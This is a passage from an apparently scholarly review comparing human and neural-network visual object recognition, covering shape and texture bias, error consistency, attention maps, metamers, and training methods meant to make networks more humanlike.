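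### Taking one cue away

Burgert and colleagues instead measured how much accuracy an observer loses without a cue. They took 800 ordinary photographs in 16 categories and made four altered versions of each. They disrupted the overall shape by cutting the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the squares. A finer 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to grey. Twenty people and a dozen networks classified the pictures, and no person saw the same photograph twice. The table gives accuracy as a share of each observer's accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

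| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, older training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| ViT, a self-attention network | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

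The older ResNet-50 lost far more from the fine shuffle than from the smoothing. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture. The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, so the improvement from 28% to 62% comes from better training. Newer designs did not always help, since EfficientNet kept only 24%.

The table also supports part of the older view. When the texture was smoothed, people lost about 2% of their accuracy and the older ResNet-50 lost 20%, roughly ten times as much. After the fine shuffle, the network lost only about three times as much as people did. Relative to people, the older network therefore depended especially on texture, although in absolute terms it depended more on local shape. The choice of photographs may affect the comparison a little, because the researchers mostly picked ones that a ResNet-50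 had classified with the greatest confidence.

Comparing the columns with each other is risky, because the alterations may differ in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' own measurements, a 6 × 6 shuffle removed more than 80% of the shape information, while the smoothing filter removed only about half of the texture information. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described every picture by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and calculated how well these separate the categories:

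J = (spread between the categories) / (spread within the categories)

An alteration that lowers J from 2 to 1 does 1 − 1/2 = 50% damage. The researchers then compared changes to shape and texture that did about the same damage, using blur to weaken texture and bending the picture like a rubber sheet to distort shape. All five convolutional networks now lost more accuracy from blur, which suggests that they relied more on texture after all.

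This doesn't settle the matter either, because blur also softens outlines. In Jiang and colleagues' measurements, blur reduced one of two indicators of shape to 57% of its original value. Geirhos and colleagues' stylised ResNet-50, which had a shape bias of 81%, was more sensitive to blur than the ordinary one, perhaps because it had come to depend on sharp edges. A large loss from blur is therefore ambiguous evidence of reliance on texture. Whether a classifier appears to rely on shape or texture seems to depend a good deal on how researchers remove each of them.

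### Two animals from the same pieces

In all these experiments, "shape" can mean a small piece of contour or the arrangement of the whole object. A network that recognises a cat by one ear is using shape, but only locally. Doshi and colleagues isolated the arrangement with visual anagrams, pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. An image generator produces both pictures at once by repeatedly adjusting the pieces so that each arrangement looks more like its animal. Since every piece occurs in both pictures, no single piece is enough to tell which animal is shown.

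The test has 72 pairs of pictures, covering nine kinds of animal. A network gets a point only if it classifies both pictures in a pair correctly, so random guessing would score about 1.2% (1/9 × 1/9). BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, which suggests that patterns along the seams between pieces are not enough to solve the task.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Anagram pairs with both correct |
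|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on pictures and text | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |

The first two networks have almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs and divide a picture into patches in the same way, but one scores more than three times as high on the anagrams. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. The best networks came close to the human score, though people again answered by choosing among icons.

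Training on stylised images and adversarial training both raised shape bias considerably but hardly changed the anagram score. Across all 86 networks the two scores correlated at 0.64, so one accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. The anagram score also predicted other abilities better, such as coping with noise (a correlation of 0.81, against 0.62 for shape bias) and relying on the object instead of the background (0.76 against 0.32). The parts of a picture that most affected the answer of a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images were often still small, textured fragments, so its shape bias of 81% seems to reflect reduced use of texture more than a human-like grasp of whole objects.

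To find the source of the good scores, the researchers also restricted each patch in DINOv2, at one stage of processing at a time, to exchanging information only with its near neighbours. This restriction sharply reduced the anagram score when applied in the middle stages. Restricting patches to exchanging information only with distant patches did little harm. The network apparently processes local detail first and determines how the parts fit together about halfway through.

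### Asking a model to look at the shape

A vision-language model connects an image network to a large language model, so that people can ask it questions about a picture. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, showed the original cue-conflict images to many such models from 2023 and 2024 and asked which of the 16 categories fitted best. Shape bias ranged from 53% to 74%, well above the 22% of an ordinary ResNet-50 and well below the human figure. Many of the models contained the same image network, a version of CLIP with a shape bias of about 60% on its own, and most scored somewhat higher.

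Asking the models for the texture lowered their shape bias, while asking for the shape usually changed it little, as if they already relied on shape about as much as they could. The researchers then had a language model search for more effective prompts. With these, the shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, ranged from 49% to 72%, and the share of images in which it recognised either cue hardly changed. People's shape bias also persisted under instruction, falling only from 96% to about 70% when Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore the shape and name the texture.

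Prompts can have this effect because the image network passes information about both shape and texture to the language model, which then favors one in its answer. The models that Gavrikov and colleagues could examine assigned nearly all their confidence to a single answer, and the other cue often did not rank second. In one model, the top two answers included both the shape and the texture for only 17.7% of the images.

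A different task suggests that these models were weaker at shape than such scores imply. Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025), in *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, showed models an irregular shape and asked which of three others was the same shape rotated. With plain colours, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Scout and five others were right 79% to 94% of the time. When random textures filled the shapes and backgrounds, accuracy fell to between 55% and 79%, compared with 33% for guessing. People made practically no errors in either version, and neither did a small network trained specifically for the task, so the pictures contained the information needed. Most models did better with outlines of familiar things, such as cars and birds, and they tended to explain their choices by naming things the shape resembled.

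These chat models are all several generations old. More recent work has looked at the image networks and at what happens inside the models. On REFINED-BIAS, three versions of OpenCLIP and three of DINOv2 all preferred shape, whereas two of the three OpenCLIP networks showed no clear preference on the original images. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image networks still mostly follow texture on a new set of cue-conflict images, and that using language during training moves them markedly towards shape. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a way to trace the effect of a prompt inside Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, by comparing how strongly the internal representation of an object expresses its shape after a prompt about shape and after a neutral prompt.

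### A score after training is not a prior

The basic observation has held up. On the same images, people mostly named the shape and older networks mostly named the texture. This difference does not depend entirely on style transfer. When Geirhos and colleagues also filled plain silhouettes with textures, people still favoured shape, although the networks' preference for texture was weaker. The size of the difference is much less certain. Texture in the background lowered the networks' scores, while unrecognisable textures probably raised people's, and the icons may have contributed to that increase. Scores also vary strongly between object categories, as *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports, so an average over 16 categories depends on which ones are included. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) uses the median over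 categories for its overall figure.

Geirhos and colleagues attributed convolutional networks' preference for texture to ImageNet, not to the networks themselves. The experiments with Navon figures and augmentation support them, and the claim that the networks are texture-biased by nature has not held up.

A shape bias of 22% describes a network after training, when its initial preferences have combined with the evidence from its training pictures. Suppose a learner starts out favouring ears over fur by 10 to 1, like the person in the earlier example, and then sees random crops that show only fur. For each crop labelled "cat", the fur rule gives the label a probability of 0.95, while the ear rule gives it 0.5 because no ears are visible. Each crop therefore shifts the odds towards fur by a factor of 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9. After ten crops the factor is about 600, and the learner favours fur by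 roughly 60 to 1. It would do badly on cue-conflict images even though it started with the human prior.

The human score likewise comes from people who have spent years looking at objects and hearing their names, so cue-conflict tests compare trained people with trained networks. To learn about their priors, researchers would have to give both the same experience. Malhotra and colleagues came closer to this when they taught people and networks new categories of coloured figures.

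### When shape is the wrong cue

Shape is not the most informative cue for every task, though researchers have often treated a higher shape bias as an improvement. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 architecture from scratch on five collections of medical images and five of satellite and aerial images, then removed one cue at a time as before. To compare collections of different difficulty, they rescaled accuracy so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the network's accuracy on unaltered images.

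On satellite images, smoothing the texture hurt performance much more than it did on everyday photographs, and removing colour also hurt. Disrupting the shape mattered less. This makes sense because a field or a residential area has no characteristic outline, and people too would recognise it by its repeating pattern. On medical images the results varied more, but removing colour caused a substantial loss in most collections. The exception was a set of chest X-rays, which were already grey. Doctors also use colour to judge skin lesions and stained tissue.

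Giving all these networks a strong preference for shape would make some of them worse. Burgert and colleagues cite a study of skin lesions in which Lucieri and others caution that pushing a network towards shape may be counterproductive in medicine, where the diagnosis can depend on several cues together.

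## Same answers, same errors, same reasons

A network that follows shape, as people do, may still recognise a cat in a different way. Researchers therefore compare networks with people in other respects too, and when they call a network "aligned with human vision" they may mean any of four things:

- It is right about as often as people are.
- It makes its mistakes on the same pictures.
- It relies on the same parts of each picture.
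- Its internal representations (the numbers it computes from a picture on the way to an answer) treat the same pictures as similar.

A network can pass one of these tests and fail the others. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) gives the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two procedures for sorting a list that always produce the same result by different steps. Identical answers therefore don't prove that two systems work alike, though very different answers are good evidence that they don't.

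### Errors on the same pictures

Error consistency measures how much two observers' errors fall on the same images, beyond the overlap expected from their accuracies alone. Suppose two observers each classify 80% of the images correctly. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they will agree on 68% by chance. They count as agreeing when both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ.

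| | Unrelated errors | Observed (example) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 70 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 10 |
| Only one right | 32 | 20 |

In the example they actually agree on 80 pictures. Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance in the same way as the kappa for agreement about textures:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

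A kappa of 1 means that the observers err on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means that their errors are unrelated. The correction for chance agreement matters most when both observers are good. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time agree on at least 90% of the pictures. If they never err on the same picture, they agree on exactly 90%, and kappa is slightly below zero.

Kappa is easier to interpret when two observers are equally accurate. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that if the second observer copies the first on some share of the pictures and answers the rest independently, kappa equals that share. A kappa of 0.375 therefore corresponds to copying on 37.5% of the pictures.

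Kappa is harder to interpret when the accuracies differ. If a person is right on 95% of the pictures and a network on 60%, they would agree on 59% by chance. They can agree on at most 65%, even if the network fails on every picture that the person gets wrong. Kappa therefore cannot exceed about 0.15, however similar the two are in other ways.

### How far people and networks err together

Two people don't make all their mistakes on the same pictures either, so the realistic ceiling for a network is the kappa between people. On the cue-conflict images described earlier, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann found these averages:

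| Pair of observers | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S has feedback connections inspired by the brain. At the time, it had the highest score on Brain-Score, a public benchmark of how well networks predict primate brain activity and behaviour. But its errors were far more like those of an ordinary ResNet-50 than those of any person. Part of the gap between people and networks on these images is probably unavoidable. People mostly named the shape and networks mostly did not, so their accuracies differ widely when shape counts as the right answer, and that difference alone keeps kappa low.

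*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 90 people, 52 networks and 17 sets of altered pictures, such as sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. The best networks were now at least as accurate as people on most of the sets, but they still made errors on different pictures than people did. Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million images, was much more accurate than people, but its error consistency with them was poor.

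On 12 of the 17 image sets, networks had become more accurate than people, and the more accurate networks did not make more humanlike errors. On the other five (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred pictures), people were still more accurate, and a network's accuracy predicted its error consistency with people almost perfectly. Some of the rise in consistency may be arithmetic, because a difference in accuracy limits kappa, and that difference shrinks as networks approach human accuracy. But a few networks trained on very large datasets, including CLIP, made errors on the sketches that were more like people's than like those of standard networks.

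Most of the other networks misclassified the same pictures, whatever their architecture. The researchers suspected that these networks had all learned the same shortcuts from the same training pictures. If so, two copies of one architecture with different training sets should agree less than two architectures with the same training set. They found evidence for this in a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs, which agreed less with a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images than with a VGG-16 trained on the same photographs. The networks' errors therefore seem to reflect their training pictures more than the inductive bias of their architecture.

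Differences between individual networks are much less certain than the gap between networks and people. Klein and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples from the 2021 answers and recalculated every score. The gap between people and networks remained, but every network's range of plausible scores overlapped with its neighbours'. Even with 400 pictures, the range for a single kappa can be 0.2 wide, about the size of the difference the 2021 study found between people and machines. Any of the top ten networks on Brain-Score could have been second best by this measure. Klein and colleagues advise using at least 1,000 pictures per observer, hard enough that observers are right about 75% of the time.

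*LAION-C* (2025) reports kappas between 0.15 and 0.45 on a newer set of distorted images, designed for models trained on huge collections from the web. These values can't be compared with the table's kappa of 0.331 between people, because they come from different images.

### Pictures ordered by how hard people find them

A network may look more or less human depending on how badly the pictures are distorted, and researchers have no obvious way to compare, say, a given amount of blur with a given loss of contrast. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, therefore rated each distortion by its effect on people. They converted accuracies p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and calculated

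score = (average for distorted pictures − average for undistorted pictures) / spread for undistorted pictures

If people are right on 95% of undistorted pictures and 80% of distorted ones, the averages are about 2.94 and 1.39. With a spread of 0.5, the score is −3.1. The 2021 data fell into four groups on this scale, from nearly undistorted pictures to ones that people could only guess at. The researchers excluded the last group from the comparison with networks because people who are guessing share no pattern of errors that a network could match. Earlier averages over all levels of distortion had included such pictures.

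Kappa doesn't depend on which wrong answer an observer gives, so Xu and colleagues also counted how often two observers who were both wrong chose the same wrong label. The two measures gave different results under some distortions. At very low contrast, for example, people largely agreed on which pictures they could recognise but not on how to label the rest.

The ranking of architectures changed with difficulty. On moderately distorted pictures, convolutional networks made errors more like people's than vision transformers (networks built on self-attention) did. On severely distorted pictures, vision transformers were closer to people, and under heavy blur or noise the kappa between convolutional networks and people was close to zero. Models trained on pictures with text, such as CLIP, did well at both levels of distortion. No network agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed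 with each other.

The families also differ in their training, so it is unclear how much of this is due to architecture. The human answers come from only four people per condition, the same answers that Klein and colleagues found insufficient for ranking individual networks. The comparison of whole families is more reliable than the position of any one network.

### Which wrong answer

A badly distorted picture carries little evidence, so the label an observer gives it should partly reflect the observer's prior. In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) looked at the direction of such mistakes. For example, if a network calls 20% of cats "dog" but only 6% of dogs "cat", the confusion is lopsided by 14 percentage points.

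The 16 categories form 120 pairs. People's errors were lopsided in about 85 pairs on average, but only by 4 percentage points. Networks' errors were lopsided in about 64 pairs, by 14 points. People thus had small biases across many pairs, while networks often gave images from several categories the same few labels. The labels that networks overused also changed much more from one distortion to another than those that people overused.

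Training on a single kind of distortion, or on a mixture of noise-like ones, made networks' confusions less lopsided than people's (2.5 to 3 points) but left them spread over fewer pairs. A third group, trained from scratch on distorted pictures, had far more lopsided confusions than people. The networks with the most human-like error consistency, including CLIP, failed on a relatively similar set of pictures to people but distributed their wrong answers differently.

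The size of the differences is more convincing evidence than the number of lopsided pairs. That number includes any difference, however tiny, so it grows with the number of answers, and it was lower for individual people than for people taken together. Every person averaged between 2.4 and 4.3 points, while the ordinary networks and those trained from scratch on distorted pictures averaged between 12 and 15. The paper also relates these patterns to how well a system copes with distortion, but in the real data differences in accuracy explain most of that relation.

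### The same parts of the picture

Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018, *Learning what and where to attend*) built an online game called ClickMe to find out which parts of a photograph matter to people. Players see a labelled photograph and paint over the parts most useful for recognising the object. A network is given only the painted areas, and the sooner it names the object, the more points the player gets. The 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of the useful parts of 196,499 ImageNet photographs. In photographs of animals, players nearly always painted the face, which is also the part that let four-month-olds tell cats from dogs.

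Players could have learned to mark what helps a network instead of what helps a person, but two checks make this unlikely to be a large problem. First, the maps agreed closely with those from an earlier game in which both players were people. Second, 120 other people had about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden picture showed an animal. Those who saw the areas marked in ClickMe reached their best performance once 40% of these areas were visible, which was only 6% of the whole picture. Those who saw areas that catch the eye needed the entire picture to reach theirs.

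*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared these maps with maps from 84 networks. A network's map shows how strongly its score would respond to a small change in each pixel. For each photograph, the researchers correlated the players' map with the network's and divided the result by 0.66, the correlation between the maps from two halves of the players. A result of 100% therefore means that a network agrees with people as well as people agree with each other.

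| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Agreement with ClickMe maps |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet33 | 63.0% | 22% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.8% | 22% |
| DenseNet121 | not given here | 38% (the highest) |

Only half of the networks did better than a single fixed map, the average of all the players' maps. That average mostly marks the middle of the picture. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement fell as accuracy rose.

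A network can use the same parts of an image as people do, but in a different way. In a further experiment, people and networks had to detect animals as increasing amounts of the important areas were shown. BagNet33's accuracy rose with the visible area in a more human-like way than any other standard network's, although its maps agreed poorly with people's and it only adds up evidence from small patches.

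A network's agreement with the maps also depends on what it is trained to do. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* compares networks trained to label pictures, to model what pictures look like, or to do both in different proportions. Agreement was highest when training combined the two with a moderate share of modelling, and lower when networks were trained for either aim alone.

### Similar on the inside

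Psychologists can study people's representations by showing them three pictures and asking which is the odd one out. Someone who sees a cat, a dog and a car will probably choose the car. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) applies the same test to networks by measuring how similar the numbers a network computes for each picture are to those for the other two. If the similarity is 0.8 for cat and dog, 0.3 for dog and car and 0.2 for cat and car, the cat and dog are the most similar pair, so the car is the odd one out. The network's score is the share of these sets of three for which its choice matches a person's, and guessing would give one in three.

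Making networks larger or changing their architecture had almost no effect on this score, while the training data and the training task mattered much more. The researchers also learned a linear transformation of each network's numbers, which can stretch some directions and shrink others. On pictures they had not used to learn it, the transformation substantially raised agreement with people. The networks already contained much of the information people use, but weighted it differently.

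Model metamers are a stricter test. In colour vision, metamers are lights that differ physically but look the same to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues made the equivalent for neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). They started from random noise and changed it until a network's activity at a chosen stage was nearly the same as for a real photograph. Its activity at every later stage was then nearly the same too, and it gave both images the same label.

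A metamer is the reverse of an adversarial perturbation, because the image can look completely different to people while the network's response hardly changes. If the network ignored only the differences that people ignore when they name objects, people should recognise its metamers. They recognised metamers from early stages fairly well. For metamers from the last stages of all ten standard image networks, their accuracy was close to chance among 16 categories, and many of the images looked like noise.

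Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people failed on. Each network therefore seems to ignore some differences that people and other networks do not, as well as those irrelevant to the task. Changes to training or architecture made metamers easier for people to recognise, but never as easy as real photographs. Networks with more recognisable metamers did not tend to predict brain activity better.

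How alien the metamers look depends on how researchers make them. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, used three procedures:

- The plain procedure only matches the network's activity. People found the result closer to the original photograph than to the starting noise 5% of the time for an ordinary ResNet-50, but 99.5% of the time for an adversarially trained one.
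- A second procedure also favours smooth, natural-looking images. Even ordinary networks then appear to share more with people.
- A third deliberately pushes the image away from the original. Almost every network then appears to share next to nothing with people.

All three are possible because a huge number of images produce nearly the same activity, and each procedure picks out different ones. An unrecognisable metamer proves that a network ignores something people need for recognition, but not what the network relies on in an ordinary photograph, where faces, fur and outlines occur together. Researchers also can't run the test in reverse, because nobody can record human brain activity in enough detail to make metamers for a person.

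### Do better networks become more like people?

If good vision requires an accurate model of the world, systems that see well might resemble each other. In 2024 Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed a general version of this idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as networks grow and learn from more varied data and tasks, their representations become more alike, because they all reflect the same reality.

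Some measurements show similarities between networks and people. Dehghani and colleagues report in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) that their largest network had a shape bias of 87%, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 and 96% for people. The 2021 study found that training networks on more data often made their errors more like people's. For years, networks that classified photographs better also better predicted the activity of neurons in monkeys.

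However, networks can agree with each other without agreeing with people. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 had a kappa of 0.711 with each other but less than 0.07 with people. If networks learn the same shortcuts from similar collections of photographs, their agreement is partly due to those collections.

In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) argue that human and machine vision are now becoming less alike. They compared hundreds of networks with recordings from the monkey inferotemporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. In the Brain-Score data, networks predicted neural activity better as their accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, but beyond that the best predictors did worse. A second set of recordings showed the same reversal. EVA-02, a network from 2023 that was more accurate than people, predicted neural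 activity only as well as MobileNetV3 from 2019.

Agreement with the ClickMe maps also rose and then fell, peaking with an adversarially trained network. The researchers found no feature of the more accurate networks, such as size, architecture or amount of training data, that explained why some predicted the neurons better than others.

One reason to be careful with this result is that "better" here means better on ImageNet. Many of ImageNet's labels are questionable, and Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the latest gains may come partly from shortcuts that work only on that dataset. A network could then become less human by adapting more closely to ImageNet, which would be weak evidence about the effects of improvement in general.

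The other objection concerns the maps. A network's map records its sensitivity to tiny changes in pixels, and adversarial training specifically reduces sensitivity to tiny changes that people would not notice. The method may therefore favour networks with such training. These networks are not especially humanlike by another standard, since Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues found that rotating pictures by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%. The objection does not apply to the decline in neural prediction, because the monkey recordings do not depend on such maps.

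Evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not show general convergence either. Caglar and colleagues tested 15 newer systems, and none of the families had the human pattern of confusions. But the best networks trained without labels or with text came close to people on the visual anagrams. So whether networks are converging on people depends on the measure. Networks have caught up in accuracy and come closer in their use of shape, but their errors have become only partly more like people's, and the most accurate networks have moved away from the ClickMe maps.

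This mixture is roughly what one would expect if training data drive the convergence. In the earlier calculation with ears, fur and background, learners with opposite priors agreed only after seeing pictures for which the rules gave different answers. A larger collection helps only if it contains more such pictures. Captions might also help, because people write them and describe what they consider important. But when Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues used CLIP to relabel all of ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, the network did no better on distorted pictures. Training a ResNet-50 by CLIP's method on pictures and text didn't work well either, so neither the labels nor the method is enough by itself.

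### Rules for a fair comparison

A difference in answers can also come from the test. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Chaz Firestone distinguishes what a system does in a particular test (its performance) from what it knows or can do (its competence). Someone who misreads a word in small print may still know the word. Likewise, a person who doesn't react to a faint pattern may be unable to see it on the screen, and a network that gives an odd label may have had no better one on its list.

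Firestone recommends giving people and networks each other's limitations when comparing them. Elsayed and colleagues blurred pictures for their networks as the eye does, and showed pictures to people for only a fraction of a second. In the 2021 study, people and networks received the same images at the same resolution and chose from the same 16 categories. People saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, to limit the feedback processing in the brain that most networks lack. These limits also narrow the conclusion, because the networks were more accurate than people who had one glance at a picture, and the researchers note that people might do better with more time.

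Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) give a checklist in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*. Researchers should isolate the property they want to compare, test humans and machines under equivalent conditions, and check whether the result holds for other pictures and tasks. They should not conclude that a mechanism is necessary merely because it is sufficient, or assume that a network that solves a task must solve it as a person would.

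Funke and colleagues found that removing a few pixels from a small piece of a photograph could reduce a network's accuracy about as sharply as people's, when the piece was among the smallest that the network could recognise. An earlier study by Ullman and colleagues, described by Linsley, Feng and Serre, had found that such a change could suddenly make a piece unrecognisable to people, but had found no such sharp drop in early networks. That study used the smallest pieces that people could recognise, which were at the limit of human ability but not necessarily of a network's.

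## Ways to give a learner human priors

Ilyas and colleagues concluded that a classifier will use the same features as people only if its designers build human priors into its training. Nobody can write such a prior down in terms of pixels, so researchers have tried to convey it indirectly. Some train networks to withstand changes that people hardly notice, or show the networks pictures as a growing child might see them. Others give the networks a different task, or train them on people's judgements about pictures.

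All of these methods raise networks' scores on some comparison with people, but a network can score more like a person without sharing the human prior. Similarly, a person who takes off their glasses has to recognise a cat by its outline because they can't see its fur clearly, but their idea of what "cat" means has not changed. The best test of a prior would be to teach the network a new category from a few labelled pictures that several cues fit equally well, and see which cue it uses.

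### Training a network to ignore what people ignore

Researchers developed adversarial training to protect classifiers from attack. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) presents it instead as a way to choose features. A network trained to withstand changes that people do not notice should come to use features more like the ones people use. Convolution, an older method, builds in the human assumption that a cat is still a cat in another part of the picture.

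To see what a network had learned, the researchers changed one photograph until the network's internal numbers for it were as close as possible to those for a second photograph. This is essentially the procedure that produced the robustified training pictures. With an ordinary network, the result often still looked like the first photograph. With an adversarially trained network, it resembled the second, even when the procedure started from random noise or the second photograph came from a category outside the training set. Matching the adversarially trained network's numbers also required a far larger change to the picture than any used in its training.

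Adversarial training also made the network's gradients easier to interpret. A gradient shows how a small change to each pixel would affect a value the network computes, and repeatedly adjusting the image along the gradient exaggerates whatever raises that value. In adversarially trained networks, this produced recognisable things, such as stripes or red limbs, and the same value gave the same thing whatever the starting picture. Ordinary networks mostly produced patterns that meant nothing to people. Other researchers had obtained attractive pictures from ordinary networks by also requiring the result to look natural, but that makes it hard to tell what comes from the network and what comes from the requirement.

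| Pictures | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| Restricted ImageNet, attack of length 3 | 4.7% | 81.9% |
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 57.9% |
| ImageNet, attack of length 3 | 0.1% | 35.2% |

The loss of accuracy is three times as large on the full ImageNet, probably because its 1,000 categories take finer detail to tell apart.

Most of this evidence is visual examples, although the researchers picked many of them at random. Later measurements support it only in part. People respond to perturbations computed from such networks, but Reznik and colleagues found that the networks still categorise unusual pictures differently from people, and Doshi and colleagues found hardly any improvement on visual anagrams.

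In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) found only a weak overall relation between how humanlike a network is and how well it resists attacks. The relation should be strong if networks resist attacks because they see as people do. They tested 118 networks, using 106 Brain-Score tests and a standard set of four attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 1/255. Average similarity to primate brain activity accounted for at most 13% of the variation in robustness. Average similarity to human behaviour accounted for 7%, and only under the weakest attack. Under the stronger attacks, many of the behavioural tests correlated negatively with robustness.

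Some individual tests predicted robustness much better, and most of these involved texture. Networks that classified cue-conflict images by shape tended to withstand attacks. This correlation does not prove that a preference for shape protects a network, since adversarial training raises shape bias and could explain part of the correlation.

### Growing up with poor eyesight

Newborn babies see a blurred, low-contrast and nearly colourless world, while networks usually train on sharp pictures from the start. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) gave networks something closer to a child's experience by altering the training pictures using published measurements of eyesight from birth to age 25. In one version, each pass through the training set stood for two months of life, so 25 years took 150 passes. The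 test pictures were always sharp and in full colour.

The researchers imitated poor sharpness by blurring. For a picture 224 pixels wide, their formula gives a blur of about 9 pixels for eyesight of 20/600 and 0.3 pixels for normal adult eyesight. They imitated weak colour vision by mixing each picture with a grey copy of itself. For contrast, they split the picture into waves of light and dark and deleted every wave whose strength fell below a threshold:

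threshold = P · β · (1 − C) / max(t / λ, 1)

P is the strength of the strongest wave in the picture, C is contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1, and t is the age in months. The researchers chose β, which sets the threshold at birth, and λ, which controls how fast the threshold falls. If C has reached 0.8 at 100 months and λ is 50, the threshold is (1 − 0.8) / 2 = 0.1 times its value at birth.

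An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories, had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. With the settings that best preserved accuracy, the developmental training raised shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. Balanced settings gave a shape bias of 83% but lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points. Settings that favoured shape gave a shape bias of 90%, about the same as in four-year-old children. The researchers had chosen these settings by comparing shape bias with accuracy on a smaller dataset, so the high scores on that dataset are partly due to selection. But the same settings worked on ecoset and ImageNet, and the balanced ones raised shape bias in eight other architectures.

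Earlier studies of this kind had mostly used blur, which turned out to contribute little. Blur alone gave a shape bias of 41%, and blur with the colour change gave 44%. The contrast change alone gave 73%, and all three changes together gave 85% in the same experiment. Lu and colleagues explain that strong waves mostly carry an object's overall structure, while weak ones mostly carry texture. Blur removes only fine detail and leaves weak, broad patterns in place.

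The order of the pictures also mattered. When the researchers shuffled the simulated ages, shape bias was clearly lower than with the natural order. In Bayesian terms, what the network learns from the early pictures acts as a prior for the later ones, and the early pictures contain little texture.

The shape preference was already strong at a simulated age of about 20 months, close to the age when it appears in children. This match is weak evidence because the researchers tuned the number of months per pass, among other settings. The network also received correct labels from simulated birth, whereas children learn to see long before they learn names.

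The training also improved accuracy on degraded pictures. Under the most severe noise, blur and bad weather, the network with balanced settings was about twice as accurate as the ordinary one. Some of the gain under blur was to be expected because the network had trained on blurred pictures, but it had not trained on noise or snow. Under a strong adversarial attack, its accuracy was 39%, against 11% for the ordinary network. Adversarially trained networks did well against attacks of this type, but they did less well with random noise and took 4.6 times as much computing time to train.

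### Which label makes the picture most probable?

A usual, "discriminative" classifier computes the probability of each label directly from the picture. A generative classifier works out how probable the picture would be under each label, and then applies Bayes' rule:

P(label | picture) ∝ P(picture | label) × P(label)

If all labels are equally probable beforehand, a generative classifier chooses the label that makes the picture most probable. This could plausibly favour the human rule, because a discriminative classifier can stop learning once fur separates cats from dogs, while a model that has to account for the whole picture must also learn about ears, legs and outlines.

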